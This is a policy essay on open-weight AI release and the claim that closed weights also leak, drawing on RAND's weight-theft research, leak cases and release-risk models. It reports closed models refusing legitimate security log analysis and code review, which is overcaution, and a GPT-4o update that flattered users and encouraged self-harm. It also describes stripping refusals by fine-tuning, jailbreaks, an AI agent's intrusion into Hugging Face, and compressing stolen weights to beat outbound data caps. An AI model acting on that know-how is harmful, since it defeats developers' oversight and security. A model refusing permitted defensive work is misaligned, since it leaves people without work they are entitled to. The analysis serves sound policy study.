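# "Closed weights leak too": a defence of open-weight AI release and the answers to it

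## The objection that a release cannot be recalled, and the reply

The debate over open-weight AI is about whether developers should publish the weights of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, billions of them in a large model, and they encode what it can do. A common objection is that nobody can recall weights once they are published. A common reply is that closed weights also get out through leaks and theft, so keeping them closed gives less protection than it seems to. Both arguments are several years old, and both came up again within a few days in July 2026, in public statements from some of the largest American AI companies.

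*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and train it further without permission or help from the company that made it.

An open-weight release puts the model's weights on the internet for anyone to download. Meta has done this with its Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did it with R1. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access instead. Users send requests to machines the developer controls and receive only the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several intermediate arrangements, including services that let customers train a closed model further without holding its weights. *Toward a Threat Actor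 Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, and both sides of this debate mostly argue as if that were right.

### What a developer can still do after launch

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, change the model or switch it off, because every request passes through the developer's service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the small example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights the same year. People were downloading that model more than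 three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and OpenAI had no control over the copies.

In a more drastic case, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as it announced that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, but it thought the finding minor and the order unjustified. Access came back on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* adds that Fable 5 returned with an improved classifier (a small AI system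 that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones) targeting that jailbreak.

The order stopped a model with hundreds of millions of users from running, and a patched version replaced it less than three weeks later. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, the same order could have ended Anthropic's own service but not the use of copies elsewhere. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the general point that developers lose control once they publish. The episode also shows why some people like open weights, since a government can't switch off a model that runs on their own computers.

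Only limited measures against misuse remain after an open release. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers. Determined ones can find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a fix but can't make anyone install it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer also can't see what people do with the model or trace abuse to its source. Users can also remove any watermark that marks the output as AI-generated.

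### The objection at full strength

OpenAI (2024) set out much of the case in its comment to the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, which had asked for views on open weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had recently caught several state-backed hacking groups using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. OpenAI argued that the companies could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, outside OpenAI's service.

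This is decent evidence that monitoring catches people, but weaker evidence that those models were dangerous, since OpenAI said in the same comment that even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky. In a report that year, the NTIA found that the evidence did not yet justify limits on open weights and recommended building the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved, according to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

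Losing the ability to monitor users would matter less if the model kept refusing dangerous requests, but people who download the weights can remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that sit between the user and the model, and a person running a private copy can leave them out. Refusals are harder to remove because they are in the weights. A developer adds them by fine-tuning, which means training a nearly finished model a bit further, in this case on examples of requests it should decline. But anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model on examples of compliance. This weakens the refusals while preserving most of the knowledge the model gained in the much longer first stage of training.

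Undoing a model's safety training can take little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites one team that did it to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. It also cites a team that removed a closed model's refusals through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Closed models therefore share this weakness, although a developer can shut down a fine-tuning service but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can at best make the process laborious.

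A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this as ten times as effective as defences added after training, but cautions that it may also weaken useful abilities. This partly answers the objection, for the kinds of knowledge that a developer can identify in advance and remove.

The reply does not answer the part of the objection about mistakes. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before it knows everything people will do with it. OpenAI said it offered GPT-3 only through its own service in 2020 partly because it could not predict the uses and wanted to be able to adjust access if some turned out to be harmful. A company that starts closed can open up later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, when it released the model in stages and published the full weights after seeing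 no significant misuse. But a company cannot take back weights it has published. If it misjudges a closed model, the damage continues until somebody notices and acts, whereas noticing doesn't help much if the model is open.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his July 2026 statement, *Our position on open-weights models*, that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open models, that their use is very difficult to monitor, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". But he says only that open models "potentially" present a higher risk. He calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good, opposes a ban, and would use testing to determine which models are too risky.

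Amodei was answering an open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It launched with 25 signatories, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, and Microsoft says the number later passed 270. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent US restrictions on open models, and he thinks worrying about such restrictions was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5. He also notes that OpenAI signed later and Anthropic did not sign.

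The signatories accept the critics' facts. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because published weights are beyond the developer's control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Both camps therefore agree that a release is irreversible. They disagree about the remedy, and specifically about whether keeping the weights closed is much of an alternative.

### The reply, and three things it can mean

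Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument that closed weights leak too in a July 2024 essay, quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* (2024). He wrote that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies do little to make it harder. He concluded that a world of closed models would most likely give the leading ones to "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries", while startups, universities and small businesses went without. He added that closed development would raise the odds that America would not lead at all.

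A year later, Fortune (2025) reported Zuckerberg saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He defended open models again in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, but he based his case on the balance of power between individuals and institutions and left out the argument about theft.

The 2026 letter gives a shorter version of the reply, arguing that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

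Zuckerberg and the signatories make different arguments, and neither makes the one that "closed weights leak too" most naturally suggests. At least three claims are involved (parity, wrong recipients and false security), and they need very different amounts of evidence.

Parity is the claim that the weights end up in public whichever route the developer takes, so publishing them adds no risk. If true, it would fully answer the irreversibility objection, but it is very hard to establish. Suppose a model would be dangerous in public hands for a period *T* after launch, until defences improve or equally capable models are widely available. Publication exposes the world for the whole of *T*. If the developer keeps the model closed, and the weights leak to the public with probability *p* after a delay *t*, the expected exposure is *p* × (*T* − *t*). With invented but plausible numbers, such as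 a danger period of 24 months and a one-in-five chance of a leak at month 12, the expected exposure is 2.4 months, compared with 24 months under publication. The two figures are close only if leaks are nearly certain and happen almost immediately. The leaks must also be public, because a thief who keeps the copy secret exposes the world only to that thief's use of it. Nobody disputes that *p* is above zero, and a single leak, such as that of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, shows no more than that.

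Zuckerberg argues that closed weights will reach hostile states, though not everyone, and that the people secrecy shuts out are harmless. His argument requires only that capable states can steal a leading model when they want it badly enough, so leaks needn't be frequent or public. A defender of open weights can't use both this argument and the parity claim about the same model, because a model that had leaked to the whole internet would have reached the startups too.

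*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives some independent support to the worry about who is left out, since it lists concentration of power among the possible harms of closed deployment, next to acute misuse among those of open deployment. But the argument has a gap. Publication also reaches criminals and would-be terrorists who could never have stolen the file, and the quoted passage doesn't mention them. The wrong-recipients claim favours release only if what startups and universities gain outweighs what those people can do.

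In his statement, Amodei separates two fears. His main fear is of an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, and he says that whether anyone publishes weights is irrelevant to it. His second fear is that powerful models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and he raises irreversibility in connection with this one. Zuckerberg's reply is about the first fear, so someone who objects to open release because of the second can accept everything Zuckerberg says about Chinese espionage and still object.

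The letter's sentence about breaches fits the third claim, false security, which is that policy should not assume closed weights will stay closed. This claim requires only that there is a real chance of theft or leakage and that policymakers are ignoring it. People with no stake in open release make similar points. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that stolen weights would pose risks like those of open ones, possibly without any of the mitigations. OpenAI told the NTIA in 2024 that the frontier capabilities of the time "will eventually proliferate widely", and urged investment in defences that do not depend on controlling the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

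Little follows from the claim that closed weights leak. If companies guard their weights badly, they could guard them better. A commenter on Slashdot gave Zuckerberg roughly that answer, telling the US to improve its counterespionage. To justify open release, the signatories also have to rely on their claims that outside researchers will find and fix flaws in open models, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that such models would favour attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to deploy.

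The two risks are not equal just because closed models can fail too. A developer that publishes its weights chooses to give them to everyone, whereas a theft may never happen. When a closed model fails in a smaller way, as Fable 5 did with its jailbreak, the developer still has its controls and can repair the damage. Even after a theft, everyone except the thief and the thief's associates still has to go through the developer's service. However, closed models are on average more capable than open ones, so a single stolen model could do more harm than a typical published one. How much this matters depends on how often anyone manages to steal one.

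## How often closed weights get out, and how hard they are to steal

The full restricted weights of strong language models have leaked to the public at least twice, both times after the developer had given copies to outsiders.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. By 3 March somebody had put them on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where anyone could download them. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but the copies stayed in circulation. Two US senators later wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how the company had assessed the risk. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to a delay *t* of about a week, which is roughly how fast leaks must happen for the parity claim to hold.

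Meta was barely guarding the file, though. Sella Nevo, who led a study of weight theft for RAND, an American research organisation, said in an interview that Meta was giving LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to publish it anyway (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

In the second case, in January 2024, a customer's employee anonymously uploaded Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, to Hugging Face. Mistral publishes its smaller models and sells access to larger ones. Miqu was close to one of the paid models, and the chief executive said Mistral had been giving it to customers fairly freely. After the leak, the chief executive suggested, half in jest, that the uploader might credit Mistral.

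Nevo doesn't think we can learn much from either leak about weights that a company is really trying to protect, and he seems right. Dozens or hundreds of people outside the two companies could have posted the files, and they had little to fear if they did. But the cases do show that handing out copies is a poor way to keep a model closed, which matters for any developer that lets partners run its model on their own machines.

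### Breaches at suppliers, and stolen access

A more recent breach hit a supplier, Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers and so holds weights that belong to other companies. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, the company said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, according to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*. It revised this in a post on 9 November, saying that for a limited set of accounts the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). David's summary of the same post specifies incomplete model weights. A second intrusion on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, exposed more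 customer data.

The Fireworks breach is a real but modest case of criminals getting at private weights. A model normally won't run with part of its weights missing. Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models, so the files were probably customers' modified versions of those, and there is no sign that they included a leading lab's flagship model. The attackers may not have been looking for weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group with financial motives, and David adds that Fireworks linked the activity to the resale of stolen access to language models. For the argument that closed weights leak too, the most useful detail is that a month passed before the company knew weights were involved.

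Stolen access is different from stolen weights, and defenders of open weights shouldn't count it as closed weights leaking. In April 2026 people without permission used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had opened only to selected organisations. Nobody reported that they had taken the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. When stolen access is resold, the victims can likewise cut it off once they notice. Greig cites Google researchers who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations, before the victims did so.

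As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed theft of a flagship model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) warns against reading too much into a clean record. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND also notes that most such attackers stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

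Nevo's main example is the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. A group that investigators tied to Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and hid a backdoor in the software's updates. About 18,000 organisations installed them. The group then chose more than 200 of these organisations to spy on, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and went undetected for an estimated 14 months. A state that copied a lab's weights in this way would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret and use the weights.

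The lack of confirmed thefts is little comfort to anyone who shares Zuckerberg's worry about hostile states. It is better evidence against the claim of parity between closed and open weights, because if guarded flagship weights were regularly reaching the public, people would be downloading them.

### What RAND's experts thought a thief could do

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the rest came from government and the security industry. It then listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, bribed employees and armed break-ins. One of them, distillation, copies a model's abilities from its outputs without access to the weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets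 of some kind.

The experts then scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities and labels OC1 to OC5. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for the bottom three classes but feasible for one or both of the top two, which consist mostly of states.

These scores are useful for ranking attackers and methods, but they don't measure how likely anyone is to complete a theft from a well-defended lab. Each score describes one operation against an average technology company with only basic security. It also counts an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain.

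For each class of attacker, RAND described a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. The resources in this table are rough figures Nevo gave in the interview.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Level that should stop it | What that level takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Ordinary commercial security products and sensible passwords |
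| OC2: professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Industry best practice, applied everywhere without gaps |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people and up to $1 million for a syndicate; an insider has less money but starts with access | SL3 | Few people with access, and software that lets them use the weights but makes copying hard |
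| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | SL4 | Isolated storage, protections built into hardware, four independent layers of security |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion | SL5 | A network cut off from the outside world, eight independent layers |

Defences are layered because any one of them can fail. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of three layers, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting through all three is one in a thousand. Nevo says this works less well against states, which may hold fifty or a hundred zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about) and so have one ready for each layer. He gives the example of China, where the law requires researchers to report the flaws they find to the government, which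 passes them to its own hackers. He also calls machine-learning software and hardware "shockingly insecure", more so than other software infrastructure.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, which any competent company can reach. SL3 takes a serious effort. At SL4, security starts to reduce productivity a lot, and one of the main measures, hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs, was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024. RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It cautiously defined SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

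The experts disagreed widely about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo describes a similar split in the interview and rejects both extremes. He says states have beaten standard industry practice too often for anyone to rely on it, but they are also known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

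When Anthropic, a leading lab, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had moved to a stricter standard, ASL-3, which aims to protect weights from criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. This is roughly equivalent to RAND's OC3. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company specifically, so Anthropic was not promising to stop the thieves Zuckerberg has in mind.

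This gives some support to his claim that theft is easy, though how easy depends on who is trying. An operation that takes hundreds of staff and millions of dollars is not easy in the ordinary sense. But RAND adds that a state which already has the tools and people pays much less than the full cost to attack one more target. A lab that actually meets SL3 should be a hard target for a criminal gang without those resources.

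### Getting the file out

RAND treats the size of a model as an advantage for the defender, whereas Zuckerberg's remark about thumb drives suggests that a model is small enough to carry off easily. The largest models take up terabytes, and a company has a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy that big than a stolen password or a page of code. It can improve that chance by capping how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND includes hardware-enforced caps in SL4, and Anthropic's 2025 measures included limits on outgoing traffic.

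Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and outbound data is capped at one megabyte per second. An intruder using the whole allowance would need about 23 days to get the file out, and would have to go unnoticed throughout.

Compressing the weights first shortens the transfer. Companies already compress models, but theirs must still run quickly for millions of users. A thief can accept a file that is slow to unpack, and so can compress it much further. A January 2026 study of weight compression found that attackers could shrink a model 16 to 100 times with little loss, which would cut the time needed to send it out from months to days. In the example above, a twentyfold reduction cuts 23 days to a little over one.

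Compression weakens caps that were set for the full file, and a defender would have to lower them a good deal to get the same protection. The experts RAND interviewed already disagreed about whether caps work at all. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious nuisance for legitimate work. But compression only helps someone who has already reached the weights, not an intruder still trying to get into the building or the network.

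### Fifty trusted employees

Some people are inside already. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major source of risk, and Nevo illustrates it with a short calculation. Imagine that a lab gives 50 employees full access to read the weights, and that its chief executive is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that none of the 50 leaks the weights is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

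0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

If 50 people have access to the weights and each can be trusted with 98% confidence not to leak them, there is a 64% chance of at least one leak. At this level of trust, a leak becomes more likely than not once 35 people have access. Nevo thinks 98% is generous, since he doubts that any chief executive could honestly claim that much confidence in each of 50 people.

He also thinks that a competent intelligence service recruits employees with a story that fits what they already believe, and that companies are wrong to picture a stranger offering money for a betrayal. In one of his examples, an employee who thinks AI should be free for everyone to use is told that the weights will go to an organisation working for that. Other employees give in to threats against their families.

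The calculation is a good argument for restricting access, but an unreliable estimate of how often weights leak. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each person's decision is independent of everyone else's, but colleagues go through the same vetting, work under the same monitoring and often share the same loyalties or grievances. In the extreme case, where all 50 would leak or none would, the chance of a leak is 2%. The true chance is presumably somewhere between that and the calculated figure, but nobody knows where.

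The 98% is also a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If each of 50 employees independently has a 99.9% chance of not leaking the weights, the chance of a leak falls to about 5%. The calculation also has no time period, so it doesn't distinguish a leak next month from one in ten years.

A lab can also reduce the risk by giving fewer people access. If 15 people have access instead of 50, and each is still 98% likely not to leak the weights, the chance of a leak is 26%. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access drops to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A lab can instead let people work with the model through software that never gives them the whole file, or require several people to approve any copy. In Nevo's example, each of the 50 employees can take the weights without anyone else's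 help, which SL3 tries to prevent.

Even if one accepts the 64%, it doesn't show that closed weights are as exposed as published ones. Using it instead of the one-in-five chance in the earlier example raises the expected public exposure from 2.4 months to about 7.7, compared with 24 months under publication. And 7.7 is too high, because an employee working for a foreign intelligence service would hand the weights over privately.

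There is strong evidence that a capable state could steal a leading lab's weights, so anyone who relies on them staying secret forever is taking a large risk. But the evidence that guarded weights are nearly certain to get out is weak. It consists mostly of two leaks from companies that were giving out copies, and an estimate of employees' loyalty, which nobody has measured.

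## Who can use stolen weights, and who can use published ones

When a state steals a model's weights, usually only that state and the developer have them. When the developer publishes them, anyone with an internet connection and enough disk space can download them. Critics of open release therefore reply that theft, even if common, spreads a model much less than publication does. A public leak, like that of the first LLaMA, falls in between.

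| | A state's secret copy | A public leak | An official release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The developer, the thief and anyone the thief shares them with | Anyone who finds a copy | Anyone |
| Reason to keep them secret | Strong | None, though the leaker will want to stay anonymous | None |
| Can firms lawfully host and improve them? | No | Doubtful | Yes, within the licence |
| Who can afford to run them | A state, easily | People who own or can rent enough hardware | Those people, plus customers of hosting companies |

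The first column is based on the assumption that a state would keep stolen weights to itself. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives some reasons to think so. Publishing the weights or selling access to them would reveal the theft and harm the state's diplomatic relations. The developer could easily confirm the theft, for example by training its model in advance to react oddly to a secret passphrase, then trying the passphrase on the suspect copy. Selling access would also bring little profit, because a country like Russia doesn't have the computing infrastructure to undercut OpenAI on price. But a thief might sell copies to other governments, and hackers who believe in open source might post the weights on principle.

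An official release comes with permission. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, as Willison notes, which lets anyone use the model, change it and sell the result. Nobody has that permission for a leaked model, but it is unclear which law a firm would break by hosting one. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that US copyright may not cover weights, because a training process produces them rather than a human author. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that a separate right protecting investment in databases might apply. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) raises trade secrecy, which requires the owner to have taken reasonable precautions. A company that gave copies to almost anyone who asked could have trouble showing that it took such precautions.

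A bank or hospital is unlikely to build its defences on a stolen model, but a criminal won't care that it was stolen. A leak may therefore give attackers a larger share of the benefit than an official release would.

### Hostile states or terrorists

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that keeping models closed shuts out startups and universities but not America's adversaries. He has a point if hostile states are the main worry, because a state that already has the weights gains little when the developer publishes them.

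Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for how much a group gains from a model's publication. Let *q* be how useful the model is to the group, and *a* the probability that the group will have an adequate substitute by a given date even without publication, through theft, a rival's release or some other route. Publication raises that probability to one, so it adds *q* × (1 − *a*).

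In Commey's illustrative figures, well-resourced attackers take about a year on average to get a substitute, and ordinary defenders about 1.4 years. If each group's chance of getting one stays constant over time, the probability of having one within a year (*a*) is 61% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Publication then adds 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers, 50% for the defenders, and nearly 100% for opportunistic misusers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. Nobody has measured the real rates, but this ranking of who gains most is plausible. If it holds, Zuckerberg is right about states, but his critics are right about everyone else who might do harm.

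Even a state that could steal the weights gains something from a release. A theft may fail, and if it succeeds, the developer will probably tighten its security, so the state may not get the next model. The state also has to limit a stolen copy to people who will keep it secret, whereas its companies could use a published model openly.

A terrorist cell or a ransomware gang gains nothing when an intelligence service steals a model, unless the copy gets out again. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of this kind of misuser, saying that publishing a model with expert-level knowledge of virology could let "inexpert rogue actors" engineer catastrophic biological weapons. The argument that China could have stolen the same model doesn't answer this warning.

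In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei proposes different remedies for his two fears. His greater fear is of authoritarian governments, and he would restrict chip sales and industrial-scale distillation to counter them. His second is of misuse and models whose own goals go wrong, for which he would require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Zuckerberg's reply addresses only the first fear, and the irreversibility objection applies only to the second.

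The two sides can easily talk past each other like this because many risk assessments include no description of the assumed attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test a model. A state programme and a lone extremist would differ on nearly all of these.

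The policy that looks best can also depend on which misusers are considered. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Keeping the model closed was best in 25% of the cases where well-resourced attackers were slowest to find a substitute, and in 13% of those where they were fastest. The harm done by opportunistic misusers mattered much more: closed access was best in under 3% of the cases with the least such harm and in 38% of those with the most. These percentages depend on ranges that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. But they suggest that proving states can steal weights is weaker support for open release than Zuckerberg's essay implies.

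### Whether release arms the defenders

Supporters of open weights have a better argument than the one about adversaries. A stolen model helps only the thief, but a published one also helps the people the thief might attack. NVIDIA and the other signatories of the July letter say that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'.

Their favourite example comes from the same month. After an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, the security team wanted to use a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading closed models through commercial services. The services' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished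 in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a later Hugging Face post that names Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused. It adds that the team used a version of GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA had compressed to run faster. Anyone can lawfully make this kind of improvement after a release, whereas the holder of a secret copy has to do all the work alone.

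Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, but Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in the team's own software. Both refused to do the full review, so the team completed it with the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

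These failures of closed models are real, but they came from the providers' rules, which a provider can change without publishing weights. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider had no way to check that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems, and could have granted a narrow exception if it had. OpenAI already gives vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and by June Anthropic had extended access to Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments. But organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for that access, which is too long for a company to wait during a break-in.

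Hugging Face said that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommended having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house before an incident. That is a good reason to want strong open models, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable model of all. The team needed a model that could make sense of attack logs, and GLM-5.2 was good enough. A rule that held back only models more dangerous than GLM-5.2 would not have affected the team's work.

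It is also uncertain whether giving both sides the same model favours the defender. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend computer systems in live contests. When a defence counted only if the system also stayed in service, the difference between attackers and defenders was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the view that attackers always win, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove the sides are equal.

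Outside a contest, many defenders don't take part. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. Defenders therefore gain the advantage only if companies invest. Hugging Face had security staff, hardware and experience with models. Free access to GLM-5.2 won't make a small firm safer if it has none of these.

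Amodei's main answer to the signatories is that the attacker's advantage could be much larger in biology. A software company can use a model to find a flaw, write a fix and send it to customers, but a hospital with the same model as the attacker still has to wait for somebody to test and manufacture a vaccine. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, to show how slow defence is even in the best case.

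He offers this as a worry, not an established fact, and wants models tested before release to settle the question. Tests can show how much a model helps an attacker, but they will be less useful for estimating how fast a country could produce and distribute a vaccine. His caution about biology seems reasonable given what is known now, and the Hugging Face case gives no reason to relax it.

Scott Alexander also has criminals and terrorists in mind, but he is less alarmed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he observes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and thinks the first few deaths would frighten governments into a ban. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no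 small attack to serve as a warning. A ban would also stop only new releases, so his argument works only if the warning comes while the models already published are still fairly weak.

### The cost of running a model

Having the weights is not enough to use them. Nathan Lambert argued this in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and some people warned about the eventual release of an equally capable open model. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he says that using such a model also takes a lot of computing power and a harness, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act. He guesses that a model of that scale might have eight trillion weights and need about 100 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, though he warns readers not to take these figures as ground truth. He concludes that far fewer people could run the model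 than could download it, and that it would mostly strengthen attackers who are already skilled.

RAND's attacker classes give a sense of who that leaves out. At Lambert's price, an amateur with $1,000 could run the model for less than two and a half hours, while a crime syndicate with $1 million could run it for 100 days. The hardware needs of existing models also favour attackers with more resources. Commey reports that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

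Lambert's estimate is the price of a whole system, but users of a published model can share one. Hosting companies run the model and charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Tom's Hardware gives Z.ai's own prices for GLM-5.2 as about $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Commey cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that a long simulated cyberattack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. Those models are less capable than the one Lambert had in mind, but most people could afford to use them at these prices.

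A misuser who rents access to a published model has less freedom than one who runs a private copy, because the hosting company can watch for abuse and ban customers. But many companies can host the same model, and the misuser can pick the least strict one. Release also makes good tools easier to find, because anyone may build and share a harness for the model, as Ng's team did with the harness it used for its security review.

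The high running costs that Lambert describes reduce the risk from theft as well as from release. A gang that managed to steal a flagship model might struggle to run it for long, and no legitimate company would host it. A well-funded state might spend $10 million on the theft alone and would hardly notice another $10,000 a day to run the model. High running costs therefore do most to stop the lone misusers whom critics of open release fear, and very little to stop the foreign governments that Zuckerberg's argument is about.

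## How much time secrecy buys, and for which models it matters

Keeping weights closed can be worthwhile even if they eventually leak, because it delays the harm. The earlier calculation assumed a single leak at a known date, but a leak could come in any month. Suppose a closed model has a chance *r* of leaking to the public each month. The probability that it has leaked by the end of month *m* is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*. The sum of these probabilities over months 1 to 24 is the expected number of months in which the public has the weights, if the month of the leak counts as a whole month. The leak rates in this table are invented.

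| | Chance of a public leak within 24 months | Expected months in public hands | Expected months if someone publishes an equal model after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published at launch | n/a | 24 | 24 |
| Closed, 2% risk a month | 38% | 5.2 | 18.4 |
| Closed, 20% risk a month | Over 99% | 20 | 21 |

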